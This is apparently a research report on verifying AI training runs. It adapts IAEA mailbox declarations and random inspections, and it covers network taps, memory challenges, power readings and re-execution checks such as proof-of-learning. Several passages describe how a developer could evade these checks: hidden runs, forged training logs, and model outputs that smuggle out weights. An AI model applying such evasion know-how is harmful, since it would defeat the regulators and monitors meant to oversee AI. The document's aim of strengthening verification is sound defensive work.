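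The verifier must also estimate how much power honest work should need, which is difficult. Suppose the chips achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed, but the developer reports 30 per cent and uses the difference for a hidden run. It would declare 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and conceal another 6 × 10^24. To catch this, the verifier must know how efficiently the declared model could have run on that cluster. Baker and colleagues list this modelling as an open problem, along with designing suitable sensors or finding existing ones. Cankaya reports a small demonstration in which Hausenloy and Li built a language-model inspector that distinguished training from inference and estimated model size. Besides power, the inspector had data on chip utilisation and memory use, which a power meter does not measure.

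### Timed questions about a machine's memory

A memory challenge tests what a machine has in memory when the challenge is issued. The verifier picks random positions in the data that the developer claims is stored there, and the machine must return the values at those positions before a very short deadline. A fast answer is evidence that the data is in that machine, because fetching it from elsewhere takes longer.

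According to Cankaya, reading a server's own working memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server adds about 1 to 2 microseconds. With carefully tuned software, response times normally vary by tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds, so Cankaya expects the extra delay to be detectable. The device that measures the time has to be under the verifier's control and close to the server. A fixed delay in a cable is easy to subtract, but the variable delays in a busy network could hide a difference of one microsecond.

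A correct answer shows very precisely when the data was in memory. The machine could not have prepared the answer before the question arrived, and it needed access to the data at that point. The answer does not show when the data was created, so a copy of last year's model would pass as easily as a copy of one from this morning.

The verifier can also use the method to check that a machine holds nothing else. The verifier fills the memory with random data that cannot be compressed, then asks for samples of it. If the machine still holds a hidden model there, it must have discarded some of the random data and will be unable to return every sample in time. Cankaya estimates that filling the volatile memory of a pod, a self-contained group of perhaps a few hundred chips, would take tens of minutes, and that filling its built-in solid-state drives would take hours.

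Wiping the pods could give the verifier a known starting point for a training run. If it wiped every pod on 4 January, including the drives, anything found there later either arrived through the taps or was computed after that date. A half-hour interruption would take only 0.03 per cent of a seventy-day run, though wiping the drives would add several hours.

Memory challenges are still far from practical use. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has demonstrated a timing test that can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network. Most of the earlier experiments Cankaya lists placed the measuring device next to the memory or inside the same computer. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, has done early tests of memory wiping. No general procedure exists yet for running the challenges on a machine while it continues most of its normal work. Cankaya treats them as an optional addition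 to the taps.

### Do both sides need to trust the same chip?

Shavit's snapshots depend on trusting the AI chip and its manufacturer. Cankaya would avoid any digital chip that both sides have to trust, and recommends that researchers give very low priority to developing such chips for use between rival states. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a flaw in a chip by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding components, and that even inspection with an electron microscope would almost certainly not reveal it. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

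In Cankaya's alternative, each side uses a processor it trusts, and the processors check each other's results. The only shared parts are simple ones that both sides can inspect, such as glass splitters. The data centre also needs guards and physical monitoring, because the design fails if the developer can get information past the taps.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: features built into AI chips, network taps, analogue sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They value on-chip features because these can record the code and data directly, while outside devices have to infer what the chip is doing. If the on-chip features worked, they might leave the smallest margin of error of any method.

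Secure hardware has known weaknesses. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, which had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's protected-computing technologies. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after the chip is made, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

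The two positions overlap. Cankaya and colleagues accept that trusted chips could add protection, as long as nothing depends on them alone. Baker and colleagues do not expect current chips to withstand a determined state, and they propose the outside devices partly for that reason. The two groups disagree mainly about where to put scarce research effort. When rivals are verifying each other, Cankaya's priorities seem right, because one hidden flaw could affect every chip of the same type and nobody could patch it. A domestic regulator that trusts the manufacturer has less reason to give up the extra evidence from chips.

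The outside devices also have serious gaps. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could hide about 40 megabits of data a second in the wording of a model's answers, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They hope to close most of this gap by making the model's outputs exactly reproducible. A developer might also bypass the taps by sending data over radio or power lines.

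The dispute matters less for dating records than for verifying their content. A compromised chip could send the hash of false weights, but the verifier would still have a correct record of when the hash arrived.

### Cost, confidentiality and readiness

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification equipment only if it costs less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, these limits would be $30 million and $3 million.

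| Record | Main costs | What the verifier might learn | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | Firmware, storage and pauses in training | When chips hold model weights | Design only |
| Hashes of network traffic | Taps, storage and physical security | Traffic patterns, unless the hashes leave on a fixed schedule | Many parts on sale, but no complete device |
| Power readings | Sensors and models of expected power use | When the chips are busy, and perhaps the type of work | Meters are common, but interpreting the readings is an open problem |
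| Memory challenges | A measuring device close to each group of chips, and some downtime | The sampled contents, unless the answers stay behind a hash | Early experiments |

Storing the traffic that the taps record is probably affordable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a developer with 100,000 chips would have to keep at most about 1,260 petabytes of outgoing traffic a year. This would need €22.5 million of hard drives, which they put at less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. More efficient formats could greatly reduce the storage cost. The estimate does not include taps on the much busier internal network, or the guards and shielding needed to keep information from bypassing the taps.

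A verifier can hold hashes without seeing the developer's data, but checking them requires someone to process the original traffic or weights. Cankaya would do this inside the developer's facility, on isolated computers supplied by each side, and would release the result only if their outputs match. By default, the result would contain little more than the hashes the verifier asked about. This protects trade secrets better than handing over logs, but the checking programs are far more complex than a tap and offer more opportunities for attack. A mismatch may also come from a fault rather than cheating, so the parties have to agree in advance on how to investigate one.

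Of these records, power readings are the only ones a domestic regulator could start collecting soon with ordinary equipment. They are most useful alongside daily commitments to the log. Baker and colleagues expect determined developers to be able to get around both the on-chip and the outside devices until research advances substantially. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration gateway would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. That is little compared with the €34 million assumed for a single seventy-day run, so a regulator could reasonably pay for a trial before making a rule that requires taps.

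## Planning unpredictable audits

Nuclear inspectors often have to check records of work that finished before they arrived. At some uranium plants, the IAEA uses mailbox declarations for this. Every day the operator enters what it has received, produced and shipped into a tamper-resistant computer, the mailbox, and keeps the material on site for an agreed time. Inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates, open the mailbox and compare the entries with the material. Because the operator must make each entry before knowing whether anyone will check it, the operator cannot limit false entries to days without an inspection.

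The IAEA uses mailboxes at some enrichment plants, fuel factories and reactors that refuel while running. Once an entry is in the mailbox, neither the operator nor the IAEA can change or remove it. *Enhancing Research Reactor Safeguards Through the Use of Mailbox Declarations*, by Milojevich, Creasy and Martinson, proposes extending mailboxes to research reactors. Operators of the riskiest reactors would file daily and the others weekly or monthly. More frequent filing leaves an operator less time to falsify data before submitting them. An AI developer would be asked to commit to its log every day or every hour for the same reason.

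### The Brookhaven calculation

The operator of an enrichment plant could falsify its entries for declared uranium, or it could process extra uranium that it never declares. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, a paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, calculated how often inspectors must visit to detect either kind of cheating. For undeclared uranium, the chance of detection is

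P = 1 − (1 − T/T0)^r

where T is the number of days on which the undeclared activity takes place, T0 is the number of days on which it could take place, and r is the number of random visits. A single visit misses the activity with probability 1 − T/T0, and all r visits miss it with that probability raised to the power r.

In their example, an operator has understated its plant's capacity by 20 per cent. It takes 19 days to use the hidden capacity to produce 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, the amount the IAEA treats as significant. The operator would avoid the 14 days of the annual stocktaking, when it knows that inspectors will be there, which leaves 351 days when it might produce the material. The inspectors need 13 random visits a year for a 50 per cent chance of arriving on one of the 19 days. If the operator used less of its capacity, production would take longer and the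 inspectors would need fewer visits.

How long a site holds declared uranium also matters, because inspectors can only weigh a cylinder while it is still there. Boyer and colleagues compared four schedules, each designed to give about a 50 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 75 kg.

| Random visits a year | Days the operator holds each cylinder | Days each visit lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 | 5 |
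| 10 | 20 | 3 |
| 14 | 14 | 3 |
| 18 | 11 | 2 |

The number of visits multiplied by the holding time is between 192 and 200 days in every row, so halving the visits roughly doubles the time the operator must wait before shipping. Boyer and colleagues thought that both sides could accept 10 to 14 visits. At the time, IAEA inspectors visited each plant up to 17 to 21 times a year, mostly on a regular schedule, and could not detect undeclared production of low-enriched uranium.

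The IAEA has since made the procedure routine. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists short-notice random inspections, backed by mailbox declarations, as part of its approach to fuel factories, and allows for them at other plants. The frequency of inspections now also depends on the country. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how inspectors concentrate on countries and processes that could yield weapons material quickly, and lists better randomisation as one way to stay within the agency's budget. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites, an average of just over two per site.

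### How many visits would catch a hidden training run?

A developer that trains an undeclared model is in a similar position to the operator with undeclared uranium. If the hidden run lasts 30 days and could happen at any time of year, the verifier needs 27 random visits for a 90 per cent chance of arriving during it.

| Length of the hidden run | Visits a year for a 50% chance | Visits a year for a 90% chance |
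|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 36 | 119 |
| 30 days | 9 | 27 |
| 60 days | 4 | 13 |
| 90 days | 3 | 9 |

These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a hidden run if they visit during one. The IAEA's glossary multiplies the probability of looking in the right place at the right time by the probability of identifying what is there. If inspectors recognised only half of the hidden runs they visited during, they would need 55 visits to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a 30-day run.

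The developer can partly choose how long a run lasts. With four times as many chips, it could finish a 30-day run in about a week, and the verifier would need more than four times as many visits to catch it. With fewer chips, the run lasts longer but takes up a smaller part of the data centre, so inspectors are less likely to recognise it. Visits therefore work best when the developer has no large stock of spare chips, which the verifier has to establish by counting the hardware.

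*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI chips, rates periodic and surprise inspections of data centres as deployable now, although they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scheme for AI audits by Brundage and colleagues, who consider the highest levels not yet feasible. The top level combines short-notice visits with hardware checks, destructive testing of samples, and monitoring designed to catch active deception. The two judgements are compatible because any regulator with the legal power can send someone to count a data centre's chips, but very few people could determine what those chips are computing if the developer wanted to mislead them.

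### How many segments to check

A verifier also has to decide how much of a declared run to check. If 1 per cent of the segments are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But if only one of 10,000 segments is false, checking 300 gives just a 3 per cent chance of finding it, and the verifier would have to check 9,500 to reach 95 per cent.

The IAEA's formula for sample size starts from the amount of cheating that would matter:

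n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing the cheating, and D is the smallest number of false items that would let the operator divert a significant amount. The earlier 60-day run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP has 1,440 hourly segments of about 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP each. To divert 10^24 FLOP to a hidden model, the developer would have to invent the figures for 48 segments. The IAEA's low, medium and high verification levels aim for detection probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 per cent, which would require checking 7, 21 and 68 segments in this case. Re-executing all 68 would take almost 5 per cent of the run's compute.

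The right sample size depends on how the developer has falsified the date. If a fresh random value was supposed to set the data order every hour and the developer relabels last year's run, practically every segment is false and one check is enough. If the developer splices in old checkpoints, only the segment with the join is false, and the verifier would need to check 1,296 of the 1,440 segments to have a 90 per cent chance of including it. In that case, the better defence is to test every segment with a method that takes little compute.

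*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme that lets customers check a provider's fine-tuning with much smaller samples. If the provider has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks of the computation, a customer who checks ten blocks has about a 65 per cent chance of detecting it. The scheme relies on deterrence, since a customer who catches the provider once will never trust it again. A regulator can't take its business elsewhere, so it needs fines large enough to deter tampering even when the provider has about a 35 per cent chance of escaping detection.

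The same work proposes checking the blocks where a particular kind of cheating would show, which can detect it with near certainty in few checks. But it also treats the existence of commitments as proof that training took place. That goes too far, at least for a regulator's purposes, because a developer can also commit to invented numbers.

### How many chips to inspect

Shavit worked out a similar sample size for chips. In his proposal, each chip occasionally records a hash of the weights in its memory, and the verifier needs to find only one chip with a hash from the forbidden run. The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is at least

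s = [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm / T)

where p is the desired chance of detection, H the compute limit, a the compute of one chip per day, T the length of the run in days, C the number of chips the developer owns, f the number of snapshots per chip per day, and Tm the length of the monitoring period.

In this example, the limit on a training run is 10^25 FLOP and the developer has 12,000 H100 chips. Shavit promises to detect only runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from the first 10^25 FLOP does not show that the run went any further. To perform the second 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, the developer needs about 3,900 chips at full speed, or 32 per cent of its stock. If each chip records a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of those chips will record at least one in that time. A chip picked at random then has about a 31 per cent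 chance of holding a snapshot from the second 10^25 FLOP, and inspecting seven random chips a month gives the verifier a 90 per cent chance of finding one.

Catching smaller runs on larger stocks of chips takes many more inspections. For a developer with 100,000 chips, Shavit's table lists 60 chip inspections a year to detect a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, 771 for about 10^25, and 24,300 for about 3 × 10^23, the size of GPT-3. If several developers might pool their chips, he would sample from all of them as if they had one owner. For a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates about 232,000 inspections a year to catch runs of 10^25 FLOP. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021.

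At each inspection, the verifier would check the chip's serial number against its list, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. A developer that didn't want inspectors in its building could send the selected chips to a neutral site. The calculation depends on firmware that does not exist yet, and it covers only chips on the verifier's list.

### A checkpoint is not a cylinder

A nuclear inspector who weighs a cylinder is measuring the uranium that the operator declared, but an auditor who examines a training checkpoint is looking at another record, which can be false even if its hash matches.

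Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues (1994), in *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification*, list three conditions that allow inspectors to draw conclusions about all of a plant's material from a random sample:

- Every item must be available for selection.
- The operator must declare the contents of the items before it knows which ones the inspectors will choose.
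- The operator must not alter an item between its selection and the check.

Hashes satisfy the last condition better than seals do, because any alteration to a record changes its hash. To meet the middle condition, the developer must commit to all its segments before anyone draws the sample.

Availability is the hard condition to meet. Uranium that an operator never declares in the mailbox still has to be somewhere in the plant, where an inspector may find it. An unregistered training run has no segment in the list, so the verifier has to inspect the hardware as well as sample the records.

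The sample should come from a random source that neither side can influence, such as the first value a random beacon publishes after the commitment. The developer clearly must not choose the sample, and an official should not either, because the official could take a bribe to pick harmless segments or could keep picking those that contain the developer's best ideas. With a beacon, both sides can recompute the selection and confirm that nobody manipulated it.

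On a visit, inspectors can also check the record against the hardware. If that morning's declaration lists 10,000 chips at work on a registered run and 2,000 idle, they can count the chips, read serial numbers, and check whether the idle ones are drawing power. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that developers file inventories of their chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment, like the itemised lists of material that nuclear plants submit. She rates the idea's feasibility as low because it needs a central authority with the power to demand such lists. That is a serious obstacle between states, but a national legislature could give its own regulator that power.

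An honest developer's records may not match what its chips did. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so in a run declared at 10^25 FLOP, the chips may have performed 1.5 × 10^25. Inspectors who did not allow for this would think that a third of the work was hidden. The declaration should therefore give both figures, so that the developer has to explain the gap before inspectors find it.

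### Notice, retention and access

Under the IAEA's standard agreements, a country gets at least a week's notice of a routine inspection, or at least 24 hours if the plant handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent. Inspectors may make some routine visits without notice. In countries that have accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, inspectors already on a site can ask to see other parts of it at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. Operators of centrifuge plants have agreed to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls within two hours.

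Even two hours' notice would usually be too long at a data centre, because a developer can stop a job and delete its files in minutes, and the chips look the same afterwards. Boyer and colleagues described a milder form of this problem at enrichment plants, where an operator might disconnect undeclared cylinders between the announcement and the inspectors' arrival. They proposed installing cameras at the connection points that the IAEA could switch on when it announced the visit. Baker and colleagues suggest using cameras at AI data centres, which already have them for security, to show whether anyone moves or tampers with the chips. But these cameras wouldn't show someone cancelling a job from a keyboard. A verifier should therefore arrive unannounced unless it will have power readings, network hashes or chip snapshots from the period between the notice and its arrival.

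Regulators can also avoid giving notice by stationing inspectors permanently at a site. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. A resident team might be worth its cost at a handful of the largest data centres.

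The retention period corresponds to the holding time. If the verifier makes 12 random visits a year and the developer deletes each checkpoint after 30 days, about 36 per cent of checkpoints will be gone before an inspector can ask for them. With a retention period of 90 days, the share falls to about 3 per cent.

Unlike a uranium plant, a developer can ship its product and keep the evidence. At the disk prices Cankaya and colleagues assumed for storing network traffic, keeping the 1,200 terabytes of hourly checkpoints from the 60-day run would cost about €21,000, while the run itself costs about €42 million at €2 per chip-hour. Keeping the other data needed to resume training could multiply the storage cost several times, but it would still be far less than the cost of the run. A regulator therefore has little reason to accept a retention period of weeks. It could require developers to keep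 every checkpoint until it has closed the audit of the run, and to keep the logs and selected checkpoints for as long as it can impose a fine. Security is a stronger objection than cost, since a thief could steal any stored copy, and a developer may reasonably ask to keep the older ones offline.

Record retention rules do not help with a hidden run, because the developer will not keep the run's files. The only evidence is what inspectors or instruments record during the run, so longer retention can't make up for fewer visits.

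Developers will also want to limit access. The IAEA lets a country ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets or sensitive technology, but the arrangements must not stop inspectors from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that nothing is undeclared. At a data centre, the developer might cover screens, escort the inspectors and forbid any copying of weights, but it should not be able to close off a room. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to check data centres for hidden rooms where a second cluster could run, which requires building plans and the right to open any door.

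### Surprise checks in practice

In 1993 the IAEA tested the mailbox procedure at a Westinghouse fuel factory in South Carolina. The mailbox was a desktop computer sealed in an aluminium box with its keyboard inside, so staff could submit data only by floppy disk. The computer dated each entry itself, and Westinghouse also faxed the data to Vienna, which gave the IAEA a copy and an arrival time outside the factory's control. Over six months, staff recorded about 2,700 transactions involving about 1,000 fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into a reactor. For most of the trial, about 80 per cent of the entries on new assemblies arrived one day after production. About 15 per cent arrived after three days because nobody filed at weekends.

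Inspectors made eight unannounced visits and needed about three hours on average to identify the assemblies they wanted to check. Their comparisons turned up discrepancies, which Fishbone and colleagues attribute to material moving during the inspection, items the inspectors could not reach, software limits and data errors. A large training cluster changes much faster than a fuel factory, so inspectors should expect mismatches there too, even when no one is cheating.

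Westinghouse was meant to hold the assemblies in storage for seven days, later reduced to four, but about 40 per cent left within seven days and about 20 per cent within four because the factory needed to pack them. The trial showed that the procedure was practical at a busy plant, but it did not test whether inspectors would detect cheating, since nobody was trying to deceive them.

A case from Iran comes closer to that test. The IAEA (2023) reports that inspectors arrived unannounced at the Fordow enrichment plant on 21 January 2023. They found that two groups of centrifuges producing uranium enriched up to 60 per cent were connected in a substantially different way from what Iran had declared. Iran then told the agency that it had made the change on 16 January, after an earlier unannounced visit that same day.

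The two visits also help to date the change. If the inspectors saw the declared arrangement on 16 January, the change must have happened between then and 21 January. Only Iran's own statement narrows it to a single day. If the visits had been a month apart, the window would have been a month. Similarly, if a verifier at a data centre finds that 2,000 chips declared as idle are training, it can date the change to the period since a visit that found them idle.

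Evidence from outside the nuclear field suggests that it also matters who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired the firms that measured their pollution, and these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants, published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to the treatment group at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other staff to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

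The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the random repeat measurements. The combination of changes would suit a regulator that relies on private auditors, because a developer that hires its own auditor can replace one who asks for files it would rather not share.

### How visits become predictable

Iran's change at Fordow came hours after an inspection. The timing may have been a coincidence, but an operator that expects no visits for a while after each inspection can use that time to act unobserved. Inspectorates create such gaps without meaning to. If the rules set 12 visits a year and the twelfth takes place in October, the developer can expect no more until January. If the verifier spaces its visits evenly to be fair, the developer can also expect none in the days after each one.

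Regulators can remedy this by deciding separately each day whether to visit. A daily chance of 7.4 per cent produces an average of 27 visits a year and a 90 per cent chance of catching a 30-day run. The developer cannot use the date of the last visit to predict the next one. The workload would be uneven, however, with about 17 to 37 visits in most years.

If a public beacon alone set the dates, the developer would see the result as soon as the verifier did. The verifier can instead pick a long secret number in January and give the developer its hash. Each morning it hashes the secret together with that day's beacon value, and it sends inspectors if the result falls within the lowest 7.4 per cent of possible values. At the end of the year it reveals the secret so the developer can confirm that nobody singled it out or spared it. If an official leaks the secret, the developer gets a few hours'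 warning of each visit but still can't work out next month's dates.

Inspecting only from Monday to Friday is another weakness, because a developer can pause its hidden run during the week and fit 30 days of training into 15 weekends. Visa applications, hotel bookings or gate pass requests can also reveal a visit in advance. Fishbone and colleagues mention that keeping their eight visits secret took great effort, even though they visited only one factory.

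Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that a future AI treaty rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with site visits as a backstop. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely and make other visits in response to anomalies or a member state's request. The proposal makes some triggers automatic because states have tended not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally. Triggered visits would use inspectors' time efficiently, but a developer that learns the thresholds can stay just below them. A verifier should therefore reserve some visits for sites where nothing looks wrong.

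The supply of inspectors may limit all of these plans. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international arms inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. If a regulator has only four people who can recognise a hidden run, a developer can try to anticipate audits by tracking where they are. The regulator can reduce this risk by sending ordinary inspectors to count chips, read serial numbers and secure the storage, while its specialists examine the results from their offices.

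## Challenging the developer to reproduce parts of a run

After auditors randomly select a segment of a run, they must check whether its figures are real. The most direct test is re-execution, in which the verifier repeats the segment's training. A hash can't show that the figures are real, because a developer can also commit to invented ones on time.

### One challenge from start to finish

Take the 60-day run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a window in which the developer received a new random value at 14:00, trained for ten minutes and sent its commitment at 14:10. A challenge modelled on SciCheck, the scheme by Nguyen and colleagues, would have five steps:

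1. The verifier waits until the developer has committed to the whole run, then uses a random value published afterwards to choose the window.
2. The developer supplies the weights at 14:00, the internal state of the procedure that adjusts them, the training code, the data with the list of batches, and the weights at 14:10. It adds a Merkle path for each file, so its commitment has to cover all of them.
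3. The verifier hashes the files and follows the paths to the root on the dated receipt. If a hash does not match, the developer has produced a different file from the one it committed to, and there is no point in running anything.
4. The verifier loads the 14:00 weights onto its own chips and trains on the same batches in the same order.
5. It measures how far its result lies from the committed weights and compares this with a tolerance fixed in advance.

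For the last step, Nguyen and colleagues calculate

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where w stands for the starting weights, w′ for the committed end weights and ŵ for the verifier's own end weights. The double bars mean straight-line distance, taken over all the weights at once. If the training moved the weights a distance of 10 and the verifier finishes 0.01 away from the committed result, the error is 0.001. If the developer did no training and filed the same weights twice, the error is exactly 1. To set the tolerance, the verifier repeats segments of an honest run of its own, takes the largest error and multiplies it by ten.

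The ten-minute window contains about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A laboratory with 1,000 H100 chips would need almost two and a half hours to repeat it, and fourteen and a half hours to repeat the full hour.

A receipt from 14:10 shows only that a file existed by then. If the segment passes the check, the verifier also has evidence that the file describes a real computation. Unless the forger has a shortcut, the end weights cannot exist before the training that produces them, so the training must have finished by 14:10. The random value from 14:00 sets the earliest time the training could have started. Without it, a relabelled run from last year would pass. The verifier still does not learn where the training happened or what the developer's other chips were doing.

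The verifier also has to examine the code and data it receives, since a program that loaded finished weights from a hidden file would give the same result every time. Baker and colleagues write that researchers still have to develop tests to detect code and data designed to fool partial re-execution. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a system for certifying training runs, limits the length of the training program so that it has no room for a hidden model and the trained model has to learn everything from the recorded data.

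### Proof-of-learning and how it failed

Jia and colleagues introduced the method in *Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice* (2021), partly so that the owner of a stolen model could prove that the owner, not the thief, had trained it. The owner keeps a log of the weights at regular intervals, the examples used at each step, signatures of the data, and the training settings. A verifier repeats some of the steps and accepts the log if the results fall within a fixed distance of the recorded ones.

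Jia and colleagues had no formal proof that this was secure. They tried several ways of faking a log and found none that gave a forger an advantage over honest training. To save work, their verifier checked only the few largest updates in each epoch (one pass through the training data), because they expected a fake log to contain large jumps.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), including all seven inventors of the method, overturned this finding in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They faked logs for two small image-recognition models using a fraction of the computation needed for training, and found two separate weaknesses.

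A forger could exploit the fixed tolerance by making every step in the log much smaller than the tolerance. The recorded step and the repeated step would then both be close to zero, and so would the difference between them. Such logs passed even when the verifier checked every step. The remedy is to measure the error relative to the size of the step, as the formula above does. Fang and colleagues found that a relative tolerance stopped all the attacks known at the time.

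The forger could also influence which steps were checked, because the verifier always picked the largest updates. The forger could compute a few large updates honestly and invent the rest. In a test with five checks per epoch, this misled the verifier every time. If the verifier instead selects segments at random after the developer has committed to them, the developer can't influence which ones are checked.

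Fang and colleagues also tested whether someone who already has the finished weights could construct a valid path to them with less computation than training takes. None of their attempts succeeded. In one, they searched the whole training set and found no example that would move a newly initialized model closer to the stolen one. But they could not rule out a better method, and they concluded that nobody can currently prove that proof-of-learning is secure.

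They therefore relied instead on commitments and timestamps to establish who came first. A forger that has to commit to its data must prepare all of it before filing and cannot tailor it later to the challenged steps. A timestamp stops a thief from submitting a copy of the owner's log and claiming to have come first. Jia and colleagues had wanted developers to publish their data, but Fang and colleagues considered this unnecessary because the developer can commit to the data and show it to the verifier privately.

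A regulator needs more evidence than a receipt showing who filed first, though that may be enough to settle a dispute between an owner and a thief. A developer can be the first to file a log and still have done the training a year before the date it claims.

### Does a model remember its latest data?

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for a kind of evidence that requires less computation. They introduced the term proof-of-training-data for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model. One of their tools relies on a model's tendency to overfit temporarily to the examples it was just trained on, so that its error on them is lower than on similar examples it has not been trained on.

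The verifier takes the checkpoint from the end of a segment and measures its error on the data declared for that segment and on comparable data from other parts of the run. A genuine checkpoint should have the lowest error on its latest data, with the advantage fading for older segments. If its error on the supposedly latest data is no lower than on data the model has not yet been trained on, the checkpoint probably belongs somewhere else. Choi and colleagues reported that, in their experiments, their procedures caught all the attacks then known from work on proof-of-learning.

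The test requires no training, so a verifier could apply it to every segment. If a million tokens from each hour were enough, with a million more for comparison, 1,000 chips could test all 1,440 hourly segments for the model with 200 billion parameters in about 48 minutes. Combined with hourly random values, the test could help find checkpoints trained on the wrong data while using little compute. However, it is uncertain whether so large a model memorizes an hour's data well enough for the test to work when it has trained on each example only once.

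Later tests exposed two limits. Liu and Sharma note that a model can remember all the declared data and still have learned from undeclared data, and the memory test detected such additions poorly in their comparison. *OVIG* describes a trial in which a dishonest provider tried to change a language model's answers on 100 chosen examples while staying within the limits of various checks. The provider succeeded in 86 per cent of cases under a version of the memory test, the same rate as with no check. Neither result rules out using the test for dating, because a verifier that only wants to know whether a checkpoint belongs to 9 January can tolerate some extra data. The test is not enough for a verifier that wants to know everything the model learned.

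### Three systems from 2026

Three recent systems repeat parts of the training, but they differ in who does the work and in what they compare.

| System | Models tested | Share repeated | Detection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciCheck, by Nguyen and colleagues | Three types of network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters | Ten segments, or 1.5–12% of a run | All runs with corrupted steps or data; 53–69% of runs with a tenth invented | 1.5–2.3 times the cost of retraining |
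| *OVIG* | Mainly 24.9 million trained parameters within a model of 4 billion, and parts of three other models | Every segment in the detection tests, 5% in the cost estimate | All tested attacks in the segments checked | 14.3% more computation than unverified training |
| Training Witnesses, by Liu and Sharma | Language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters | 1% of updates | Nearly all changes to the data large enough to plant harmful behaviour | At most 1.19 times the training time and 1.11 times the memory |

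SciCheck did poorly on runs with a tenth invented, mostly because ten draws often miss the false part. When half the run was invented, no forgeries passed. The system seems to need a prohibitive amount of compute, largely because the verifier trains a complete reference run to learn what honest statistics look like. Re-execution took less than a second and a half per submission, and used alone it was as accurate as the full system or slightly more so. A regulator could therefore leave out the statistical part, though it would still need some honest training to set the tolerance. Checks of one network type rejected 4.4 per cent of honest runs.

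A flaw in SciCheck's schedule would matter more to a regulator. To save storage, the scientist commits at the end of each epoch, learns which segments the verifier wants and deletes the others. Once the verifier has drawn all ten segments, the scientist can fake the rest of the run without being caught. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving each segment its own independent chance of selection, so that the scientist can't use past draws to predict future ones.

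*OVIG* is meant for customers who pay an outside provider to fine-tune a model. A committee repeats the selected segments and then compares gradients, the lists of numbers that indicate how training would adjust each weight next. In the detection tests, the provider skipped a tenth of a batch, reused an old update, calculated with lower precision or altered the data. The check found all 200 attacked segments in each set of 1,000 and rejected none of the honest ones. In a more demanding test, the provider tried to change 100 chosen answers. It succeeded in 86 per cent of cases without checks and in none when it had to stay within *OVIG*'s limits. These results depend on most committee members being honest, and they don't cover attacks on the internal state of the training procedure.

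Training Witnesses moves the checking to the developer's machines. A recording program runs beside the training software. At every update, it stores a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the weights before and after, and adds them to a signed chain. It waits until they are in the chain before deciding at random whether to repeat the update. The verifier can later read the chain on one ordinary processor core, so a regulator wouldn't need its own large cluster. The developer does the extra computing instead. A slowdown by a factor of 1.19 would add about eleven days and €8 million to the 60-day run, at the €2 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

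The chain could also help show when the records were created. Its first record contains a timestamp and a number that the system uses only once. The timestamp is weak evidence if it comes from the developer's clock, but a number supplied by the verifier would show that the chain began after the verifier sent that number. In the version that Liu and Sharma built for a public leaderboard, an outside server receives the records during training and could log when each one arrives.

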